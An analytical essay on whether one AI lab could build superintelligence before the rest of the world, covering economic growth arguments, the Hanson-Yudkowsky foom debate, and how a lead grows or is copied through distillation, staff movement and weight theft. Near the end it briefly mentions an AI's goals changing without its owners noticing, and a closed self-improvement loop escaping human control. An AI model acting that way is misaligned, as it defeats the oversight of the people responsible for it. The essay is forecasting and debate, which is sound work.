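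*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether such trends apply at all. It argues that people would predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York by working out what the explosion does, not by looking at the speed of past economic transitions. One commenter replied that the post offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will grow. Researchers now have one, because they can estimate the returns to software research directly, but their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration and so haven't settled the question either.

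### Broad automation

Erdil and Barnett expect growth to become perhaps ten times as fast as it is today, but they don't think research will be the main cause. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private research and development contributed 0.2 percentage points of that growth and public research contributed about the same, so research accounted for roughly a fifth of the total. About half came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

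The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research. Erdil and Barnett imagine a "general automation explosion", in which more computing power lets AI take over more ordinary tasks, and the larger economy pays for still more computing power.

They also argue that research is hard to automate fully. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them. They expect AI to take over many jobs that are more routine before it can do all of a researcher's work.

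This is a good argument about where AI will create economic value, but a weaker one about where better AI will come from. Research may explain a fifth of American productivity growth, but it explains much more of the growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, used because the rates multiply, better algorithms account for 45% of that growth, better chips for 17%, and higher spending for the remaining 38%. Erdil and Barnett would probably reply that researchers needed the extra chips to find the better algorithms, and they must be partly right.

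Medical science is also a poor model for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, and the company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. Erdil and Barnett had cited decades of partial automation without dramatic acceleration as evidence that research has bottlenecks. That evidence is weaker now, at least for AI research. Their prediction about full automation could still come true, since people at Anthropic continue to choose the problems.

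Both authors accept that AI can become extremely capable. One of them wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will eventually match or exceed humans in virtually all domains. Erdil has since left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, the two find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two.

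### Cognitive industrialization

Genewein and colleagues describe how broad automation could happen even if the best AI stopped improving and investment stopped growing. Better chips and more efficient algorithms would still cut the cost of running today's AI at least fourfold each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing power now would cost about $240,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and less than $1,000 after ten.

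They call the result "cognitive industrialization". Work that today's AI can do would become a commodity, and customers could easily switch suppliers. Their examples of such work include finding and patching nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In a decade, almost anyone might be able to order work on that scale for a few dollars.

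The forecast has some exceptions. A company that defends itself against hackers may need the best AI, because the attackers will have cheap AI too. Developers may also use much of the growing supply of computing power for their own research. Tasks that only humans can do would hold back the rest of the economy, so companies would be under more pressure to automate those tasks.

Genewein and colleagues think millions of human-level systems could be superhuman through scale alone, although cheap copies of today's AI are not a superintelligence by themselves. If they are right, falling costs would eventually let many organisations build a superintelligence this way. An organisation with unusually many chips would probably still do it first, years before it became cheap for everyone else.

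### AI as normal technology

Cheap AI changes little until people reorganise their work around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that this will take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a new species with its own plans. In the essay's subtitle, they present this view as an alternative to seeing AI "as a potential superintelligence".

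Their position in 2026 is more conditional. At a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement as well as the spread of AI. They still hold that the speed of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI progress.

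Anthropic's figures on research automation did not persuade Narayanan that an intelligence explosion was close. He noted that the share of work at the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still 0%. He also compared AI research with programming. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much their users have gained. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

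The comparison is reasonable but doesn't quite fit Anthropic, whose models have also been improving faster. Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop would be different, because people could lose control of it. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than how much computing power a lab uses.

Slow adoption also matters less for superintelligence than for jobs or economic growth. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise, but a system in one company's data centre could outperform tens of thousands of experts before any of these institutions has reorganised. Slow adoption would delay that system mainly by reducing the money and chips available to build it.

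### Could one project still get there first?

One project can be the first to build a superintelligence even if all the inputs come from the wider economy. Anthropic expects AI to become able to design its own successor only "given enough compute", which other companies have to supply.

Suppose superintelligence requires 100,000 times as much effective compute as a project has today, an arbitrary number since nobody knows the real one. If all three inputs keep growing at the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the project would reach that level in 4.8 years. More and better chips would multiply effective compute by about 540, and better algorithms, many of them from other labs, would multiply it by about 190. In this case, most of the improvement would come from outside the project.

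If the project's own AI makes its algorithms improve 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, while its supply of chips grows as before, the project gets there in 3.3 years. Chips now contribute a factor of only about 76, and algorithms about 1,300. The project still buys from the same suppliers, but it makes most of the improvement itself. It finishes a year and a half ahead of a competitor that stays on the old trend, though most of that lead would disappear if the competitor could quickly copy the new algorithms.

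The economy-wide account is strongest if AI doesn't speed up algorithm research much, or if better algorithms can't substitute for more chips. Progress would then depend on the slower loops, and many labs could buy the same chips at about the same time. A single project would be less likely to get far ahead, though one might still reach superintelligence first. Hanson's growth data, Erdil and Barnett's productivity figures and the slow spread of past technologies don't show that superintelligence needs anything a single project couldn't make or buy.

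## Whether intelligence can be improved in one place

Hanson has another argument against the lone project, based on the nature of intelligence. If being intelligent means having thousands of separate skills, no single discovery can make an AI much smarter. A project would have to improve the skills one at a time, which the rest of the world is already doing with far more people and money.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether intelligence can be improved in one place. They began in November 2008 with a long exchange of blog posts, and they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and later essays in about 700 pages. "Foom" is their word for a jump in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than anything around it.

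Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better and better tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but using its own inventions didn't make it radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

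Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse saves its designer some time but does not give the designer a better brain. But he accepted Hanson's whole list of factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, and added to it. One of Hanson's factors was "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than on many small ones. Much of their dispute is therefore about how lumpy intelligence is.

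### Modules and the blacksmith

Hanson gave a compact version of his argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

1. "Intelligence" is a name for the ability to do many mental tasks, averaged over those tasks.
2. Most tasks use many modules, which are specialised pieces of mental machinery. Evolution gave human brains a large stock of good ones, and programmers have spent decades building up libraries of them for computers.
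3. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
4. Innovators all over the world improve these modules and usually sell access to what they find. The overall design of a system, its architecture, matters much less than getting the details right.
5. Therefore one project cannot make its AI more intelligent vastly faster than the rest of the world improves its own software.

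Hanson thinks people who imagine one project inventing superintelligence are making a mistake that someone in the year 1000 might have made about industry. If this person had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, carries it to the town square and makes everyone bow to it. Real industry took thousands of inventions and operates in thousands of places.

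The analogy is weaker for software, because a lab can put every module it owns or licenses into one data centre, while a steel mill can't be copied into another building. The analogy also compares a lab to a single blacksmith. No individual used industry to take over the world, but industrialised Europe came to dominate much of it, and a company with thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars is between the two in size.

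The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Hanson supported partly from personal experience. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He added more reasons in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, including fifteen in a single paragraph, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. For example, Hanson says that better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware, and that brains resemble cities and economies, in which having many capable details matters more than the overall plan. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

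### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts. Evolution had little time to build separate modules for algebra, law and rocket design, and our ancestors practised none of these. A small number of biological changes apparently made humans better at nearly everything. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the important differences are in its algorithms. If so, a few changes to an AI's architecture might also make it better at nearly everything, and one lab could find them. He guessed that about ten insights were missing, or perhaps only one or two important ones.

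Hanson replies, in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that humans beat other primates mainly through culture, by sharing what they learned. He argues that the difference between human and other primate brains at first only let humans innovate faster, without directly making them perform better. He adds that culture plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference between brains could have had a huge effect.

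A simple model shows how that might work. Suppose each generation invents ten useful tricks and passes on a fixed share of all the tricks it knows. The stock of tricks levels off at 20 if the share is 50%, at 100 if it is 90%, and at 1,000 if it is 99%. Going from 90% to 99% gives the species ten times as many tricks, although no individual has become better at inventing.

This explains why people with modern brains lived as hunters for so long before they built cities, which brain architecture alone does not explain. In the debate, Hanson imagined leaving some humans with a better brain architecture in a forest. The rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have everything our civilisation has accumulated.

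But in a few months of training, an AI project's models absorb a large part of what humanity has written, and the project can copy whatever one model has learned to a million others. The need for culture would therefore hold a project back only where it requires knowledge that nobody has written down or that it has to discover for itself. Hanson also concedes in his reply that a modest change in one kind of brain eventually transformed the world, but this doesn't show whether such a change would work as quickly in a machine that already has human culture.

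### One training method, many abilities

Modern AI is a better test than apes are. Hanson's favourite example in 2008 was Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts by hand into a huge logical database. He thought its knowledge base had "a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and he expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Cyc's founder believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the world.

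Developers build a language model by training one large neural network to predict the next piece of text. The same network learns to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, without anyone writing a separate module for each task. This undermines the idea that people have to invent the modules one by one, but it doesn't refute Hanson's second premise, because the network may well form something like modules inside itself.

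Different abilities also tend to improve together. The Epoch Capabilities Index can sum up a model in one number only because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. As a small example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that index and was only three points behind on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

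Hanson answered this kind of evidence before language models existed. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and he pointed out that independent modules could produce this pattern without any general faculty if most tasks use many modules. Suppose there are 100 modules whose qualities vary independently from person to person, and each task depends equally on a random 50. Any two tasks then share 25 modules on average, half of what each one uses, so people's scores on them have a correlation of about 0.5.

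That answer works for people, but it doesn't help Hanson much with AI. If a larger network or a better training method improves most modules at once, a project can improve intelligence in one place, however many modules there are. The question is therefore whether a change made for one purpose also improves other abilities.

There are signs that training a model in one area can improve its abilities in others. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a state's in its Mythos model. Hacking is close to programming, which labs train their models to do intensively, so the skill did not have to transfer far. But if Anthropic wasn't aiming for it, it was still a large gain that nobody had to engineer separately.

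Forecasting is further from programming. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Most of these systems come from startups that add specialised software to an AI, but ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If forecasting depended mainly on specialised software, the ordinary models should be much further behind. The startups' work is useful, but a lab that ignored it would apparently reach the same level only about six months later.

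In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. More proofs followed, including some from Google. In 2014, Hanson still thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

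The proof is good evidence that one laboratory's general-purpose AI can surpass what a whole academic field had achieved on a problem. It is weaker evidence that ability spreads by itself from one subject to another, because labs train their models heavily on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Claude also presumably drew on more than a century of published mathematics, so Hanson could reasonably say that it started with an enormous stock of other people's modules. But Anthropic did not have to pay the mathematicians who did that work or wait for them to join the project.

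### Uneven abilities and a mass of detail

AI systems still have surprising weaknesses. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an interview from the same month as the Riemann proof, Ege Erdil predicts that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests that it couldn't yet do either reliably. A superintelligent researcher wouldn't need to fold laundry, but it would need the sort of quick learning that mastering an unfamiliar video game takes.

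Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but also says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says it is totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure the gap between AI performance on clean tasks and on messy ones, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

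A model can even improve in some ways while getting worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra scores close to the top on combined benchmarks, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found that it had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. A combined index can miss this because it measures only what its benchmarks test.

Part of the unevenness comes from how developers train these systems. After general training on text, they use reinforcement learning on large collections of purpose-built tasks, such as broken programs to repair and problems with checkable answers. Models tend to be strongest in the areas these tasks cover. In *Large language models are general but not that general*, Andrew Ng accepts that language models are more general than earlier AI, but writes that improving their knowledge is a more "piecemeal process" than people realise. This resembles Hanson's picture of many separate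 improvements, except that all the tasks train the same network, so training on one may improve performance on others.

Hanson was also right that the work involves a lot of detail. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 attempt to score the two men's predictions, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. Google's PaLM 2 paper credited more people with work on the data (18) than on the architecture.

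Yudkowsky badly underestimated the resources required, guessing that a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as smart as a human. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader estimates that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times as efficient on one measure, while the computing power used per training run grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed less than 30% of the combined growth. Another reader objects that even 44 overstates general progress, because it comes from one narrow test.

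Intelligence turned out to be lumpy in that a single, fairly simple method produces a very wide range of abilities, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But making the method work well took huge amounts of computing power, most of the text people had put online, and years of small corrections, which fits Hanson's view better.

### Who predicted better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the material from 2008 to 2013 and picks out predictions on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023. It compares how surprised someone who believed Hanson and someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been by the following years.

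| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but weak evidence |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Increasingly | Hanson |
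| What drives progress? | Mainly algorithms | Mainly hardware and knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Much less with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| Do simple designs work across many domains? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Unclear |

The overall verdict is that Hanson "probably does a little better", though other weightings would give anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

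The two unclear questions matter most for whether intelligence can be improved in one place. On human knowledge, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson thought this was only slight evidence because his view had always been consistent with narrow tools improving quickly without such knowledge. GPT-4, which was far more general, needed a large share of everything humans had written.

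On simple designs, the scorer favours Hanson if the disagreement was about whether progress takes a few big insights or many small ones, and Yudkowsky if it was about whether a simple system can do many different things. Yudkowsky has said he argued during the debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex" and can still design cars. The scorer searched the book for this argument and could not find it.

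The exercise has other weaknesses. Seven questions are a small sample, and someone had to choose and interpret them. The scorer admits to skim-reading parts of the book and probably missing some predictions. Readers also disputed some of the verdicts. One pointed out that developers can't simply merge two language models unless the models share a starting point and early training, so sharing what they have learned may be harder than the verdict implies. Another argued that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc shows he would not have expected deep learning to work at all.

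A third reader concluded that the generality of AI designs and how early it arrived favour Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world favours Hanson. This summary seems fairer to me than the total score, and events since 2023 have strengthened both halves.

### What each has said since

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has conceded much. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky thinks that events turned out even further from Hanson's view than he himself had expected, because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and more general abilities than he had argued for. He attributes the need for enormous computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to any basic fact about computer science. If he is right, an AI that was better at research might find designs that need far fewer chips, which would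 make a single project much more self-sufficient. Nobody has found such a design yet, so his explanation is hard to test.

*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast, Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. It points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. This shows that human level is not a natural stopping point. But Go is a single game with clear rules, so the example doesn't show that thousands of abilities would pass human level together.

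Some researchers still expect someone to find a simple core of intelligence. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he is much closer to the old "brain in a box in a basement" picture than the vast majority of AI safety researchers are. He says most of them consider that scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already disproved.

Hanson has kept to his view that progress comes in small steps. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that in 2019 he saw no difference between the AI boom and earlier ones, a judgement that now looks wrong. In *AI Risk, Again*, from March 2023, he accepted that humans, farming and industry each probably owed their rise to one underlying innovation. But he noted that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that in each case large parts of the world grew together. Some people thought that ChatGPT's method could reach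 human level or beyond with enough data and hardware. Hanson replied that even then, the system would need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures before it could try to improve itself rapidly, and that it might still fail.

A month later, Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, put the probability of a disaster caused by one AI's explosive growth at "much less than one percent". He reasoned that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that stay secret inside one project for long, so all three together must be rarer still. A reader objected that the first two tend to go together, since a technology that improves the ability to improve itself would also produce sudden progress. If so, the combination is less rare than Hanson's argument suggests. His estimate also depends on a chain of further events,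 such as the AI's goals changing and its owners failing to notice, so it is not an estimate of whether one project could build a superintelligence.

### How much of Hanson's premise survives

Hanson's claim that intelligence can't be improved in one place now looks wrong. A lab that trains a larger network, or finds a better way to train it, can improve programming, mathematics, forecasting and much else at the same time.

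A weaker version of the claim has held up well. Broad ability depends on an enormous amount of detailed knowledge and engineering, more than a lone genius or a small team could have supplied. AI still lacks some abilities, and developers may have to add many of them separately. Superintelligence might need thousands more such improvements.

This version doesn't show that superintelligence must come from the wider AI ecosystem, because many improvements don't necessarily require many organisations. Hanson wrote in 2014 that creating a much better innovator would take far more innovation than projects the size of those that produced nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. The Manhattan Project cost $30–40 billion in today's money, and Anthropic has recently been spending about that much a year on computing power. Anthropic can pay specialists to write training tasks for law or medicine, and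 its own models can write and test many more. If a project had the equivalent of millions of researchers, it could work on thousands of modules at once.

A project that has trained on the world's existing knowledge doesn't need the world to produce it again. Knowledge it hasn't trained on is harder to get. Much of what people know about running a factory or treating a patient has never been written down, and some questions need physical experiments. A project can still hire people who know these things, buy laboratory time, or learn from customers who use its AI at work. These take time and make secrecy harder, but Hanson hasn't named a module that no single organisation could build, buy or learn from others.

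His argument was mostly about relative speed. To overtake the rest of the world combined, a project has to innovate faster than everyone else together. It doesn't have to do that to build a system better than tens of thousands of experts, because it can keep using everyone else's improvements while it builds the system.

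## Whether the leading project's advantage grows or is copied away

A project that uses other projects' improvements has to expect them to use its improvements too. If rivals learn its methods within weeks, it may reach superintelligence first, but rivals will soon reach it too. If they can't learn its methods, a small lead could become a very large one.

Yudkowsky introduces the problem by asking why the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, given that knowledge helps people discover more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. China grew faster because it could easily import what richer countries had already worked out.

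His opposite case is the hominids, the branch of apes that led to humans. The genetic changes that improved their brains never reached the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees fell further behind. Compounding gains produce a runaway leader only when they don't spread to competitors. If viruses had regularly carried useful genes between the two species, hominids would not have gotten far ahead, even if every improvement in their brains had made the next one easier.

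### The local and global extremes

Yudkowsky describes two imaginary intelligence explosions, one as local as possible and the other as global as possible:

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | A few leaders | Very many |
| Secrecy | Leaders publish little of their research | Projects keep very few innovations secret |
| Ease of transfer | AI designs differ so much that one project's improvements are useless to another | Designs are alike, so AIs trade code and learned content freely |
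| Best use of an innovation | Keep it and use it | Sell it to many other AIs |
| Source of improvement | Each AI's own work | Mostly the rest of the AI economy |
| Final jump | Large, and late in the process | Small, with rivals close behind throughout |

He illustrates selling with Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself. In the global case, an AI project with a better algorithm likewise sells it widely. He illustrates the final jump by imagining that nobody gets 90% of the way to predicting protein structures before somebody else is 88% of the way there.

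The leading labs of 2026 fit the local column in some rows and the global column in others. They are few and keep most of their training methods secret. But their designs are much more alike than those of 2013, when Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case partly because different approaches to AI were incompatible. Even then, he thought Hanson had a good argument that this might change. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which helped persuade him that the global case was "not completely unthinkable".

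Labs sell access to their models but keep the methods behind them secret, so a lab can earn money from an innovation without handing it to competitors.

The size of the final jump can matter more than everything else in the table. Suppose a simple trick gave whoever found it a superintelligence within five seconds, which even Yudkowsky considers implausible. No rival would find the trick in the same five seconds, and its owner would have no reason to sell it, because using it would be worth more than any price a buyer could offer. In general, a project has more reason to keep an innovation secret when the innovation produces gains quickly.

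### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects have the same number of chips and follow the same growth curve, but one is three months ahead. If capability, measured here by software efficiency, doubles every six months, the leader is always half a doubling ahead, or 1.41 times as capable. If growth slows, this ratio shrinks. In the earlier example with $r = 0.5$, the leader is 1.33 times as capable after six months but only 1.11 times as capable after two years.

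With $r = 2$, efficiency is proportional to one over the square of the time left before the model's curve becomes infinite. If the leader has $t$ months left, the follower has $t + 3$, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{t+3}{t}\right)^2$$

This ratio is about 1.6 when the leader has 12 months left, 16 when it has one month, and 169 when it has one week (a quarter of a month). It grows even though the follower is doing exactly what the leader did three months earlier, because the leader now gets far more done in three months than it used to.

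No real project could follow this curve to the end, but the leader can still get far ahead, because its advantage depends on how many doublings fit into its lead. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would bring one doubling every month or two. At that pace, a three-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 2.8 to 8. If the doubling time fell to a week and stayed there, three months would allow 13 doublings, a factor of about 8,000.

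The advantage could also be temporary. If the leader reaches the best possible software for its chips, it stops improving, and the follower catches up three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to obtain many more chips or to stop the follower.

Now suppose the follower can copy each of the leader's methods one month after the leader starts using it. It is then only one month behind instead of three:

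| Leader's time left | Leader's advantage without copying | With copying after one month | Copying delay that would keep the advantage at 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4 times | 1 week |
| 1 week | 169 times | 25 times | 2 days |

Copying greatly reduces the leading project's advantage, but if the leader is speeding up and the copying delay stays fixed, the gap still grows. To keep the gap steady, the follower has to keep shortening the delay. The follower's own AI might help it do that, but the leader has the most reason to guard its methods when a month's delay sets the follower back the most.

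A follower can also catch up by using more chips. In this model, if the leader has 12 months left, a follower that is three months behind needs only 25% more chips from then on to finish at the same time. If the leader has one month left, the follower needs 4 times as many chips, and if it has one week, 13 times as many. A rival that waits until the lead looks alarming may therefore be too late to catch up this way.

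### How methods spread

Of the ways a lab's ideas can reach competitors, publication is the easiest to stop. Yudkowsky mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions, and hedge funds, which keep their trading methods secret. AI companies already do much the same. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's report.

Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, though trade secret law still applies. A lab can slow this spread of knowledge by limiting how many people know about each project. The spread may also slow without anyone planning it if AI systems do most of the research, because fewer employees will understand the newest methods and the AI systems can't leave for a competitor.

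In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. A follower can buy access to the leader's model, collect its answers to many questions and use them as training data. This transfers some of the model's abilities without revealing how the leader produced them. Anthropic has a safeguard against distillation in its Fable models and keeps the mechanism secret. A lab could prevent this kind of copying completely by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose revenue it needs for chips.

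Anyone can copy an open-weight model, though usually not the data and methods used to train it. This copying depends on developers continuing to release weights, and some have become more selective. Epoch AI's data on open and closed models lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the developers' own servers. Both companies had released the weights of earlier models.

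Theft could transfer more of the leading project's advantage at once than any other kind of copying. A model's weights are stored in a file, so someone who steals the weights of an automated AI researcher has the researcher itself. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and might not learn how to train the next version without the copies' help. As AI takes over more of the research, stealing weights becomes more valuable and hiring away human researchers becomes less valuable. Better security would help prevent theft, but it has to work against governments as well as criminals.

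Secrecy and security can't stop a rival from finding the same method independently. Labs that use similar chips, read the same earlier papers and hire people with the same training will often try the same ideas.

### Leads between companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index roughly measures how far ahead the leaders have been. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents almost four weeks of progress. Between then and June 2026, 13 models set a new record. OpenAI built ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one.

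Epoch AI's scores and release dates show how long a rival took to pass some of those records:

| Record holder | Released | First model from another company to beat it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 7 months |
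| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |

Tiny differences in score would change some of these times a lot. The seven months for o3 would have been 12 weeks if Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 0.2 points higher. The 90% interval for a typical leading model's score in 2026 is also about five points wide, or more than four months of progress. A three-month lead is therefore close to the smallest the index can detect.

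The order at the top of Epoch AI's index kept changing in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record on mathematics, but Fable was three points ahead on software engineering, which may matter more for building the next model. By 23 October, Epoch AI had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot with Claude Opus 5.5. The revision to Fable's score was as large as Astra's earlier lead over it. In November, Hong (2026) tested the two new models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again one was from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI.

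### Chinese and open-weight models

The same data show Chinese developers a few months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after an American model first passed that level. In November 2025, the best Chinese model was almost seven months behind. The gap was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than every American model released before OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier.

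Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones. For the first months of 2026, it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't match well. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the pair of models that Epoch AI uses to illustrate the gap. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score, so it can be short even if the best closed model has since moved far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from another index, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. It matched a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier,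 but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute has a similar estimate for cybersecurity, 4–7 months. General benchmarks may understate the lag, since trailing developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

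### Cheaper copies of old abilities

Followers pay less than leaders did for the same ability. If the price of a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 13-fold a year, as the estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues suggest, someone who waits three months pays between half and two-thirds of the original price. In an extreme case, Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

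Prices of leading models can fall too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new models cost less than the previous versions, although they are more capable and up to 30% faster.

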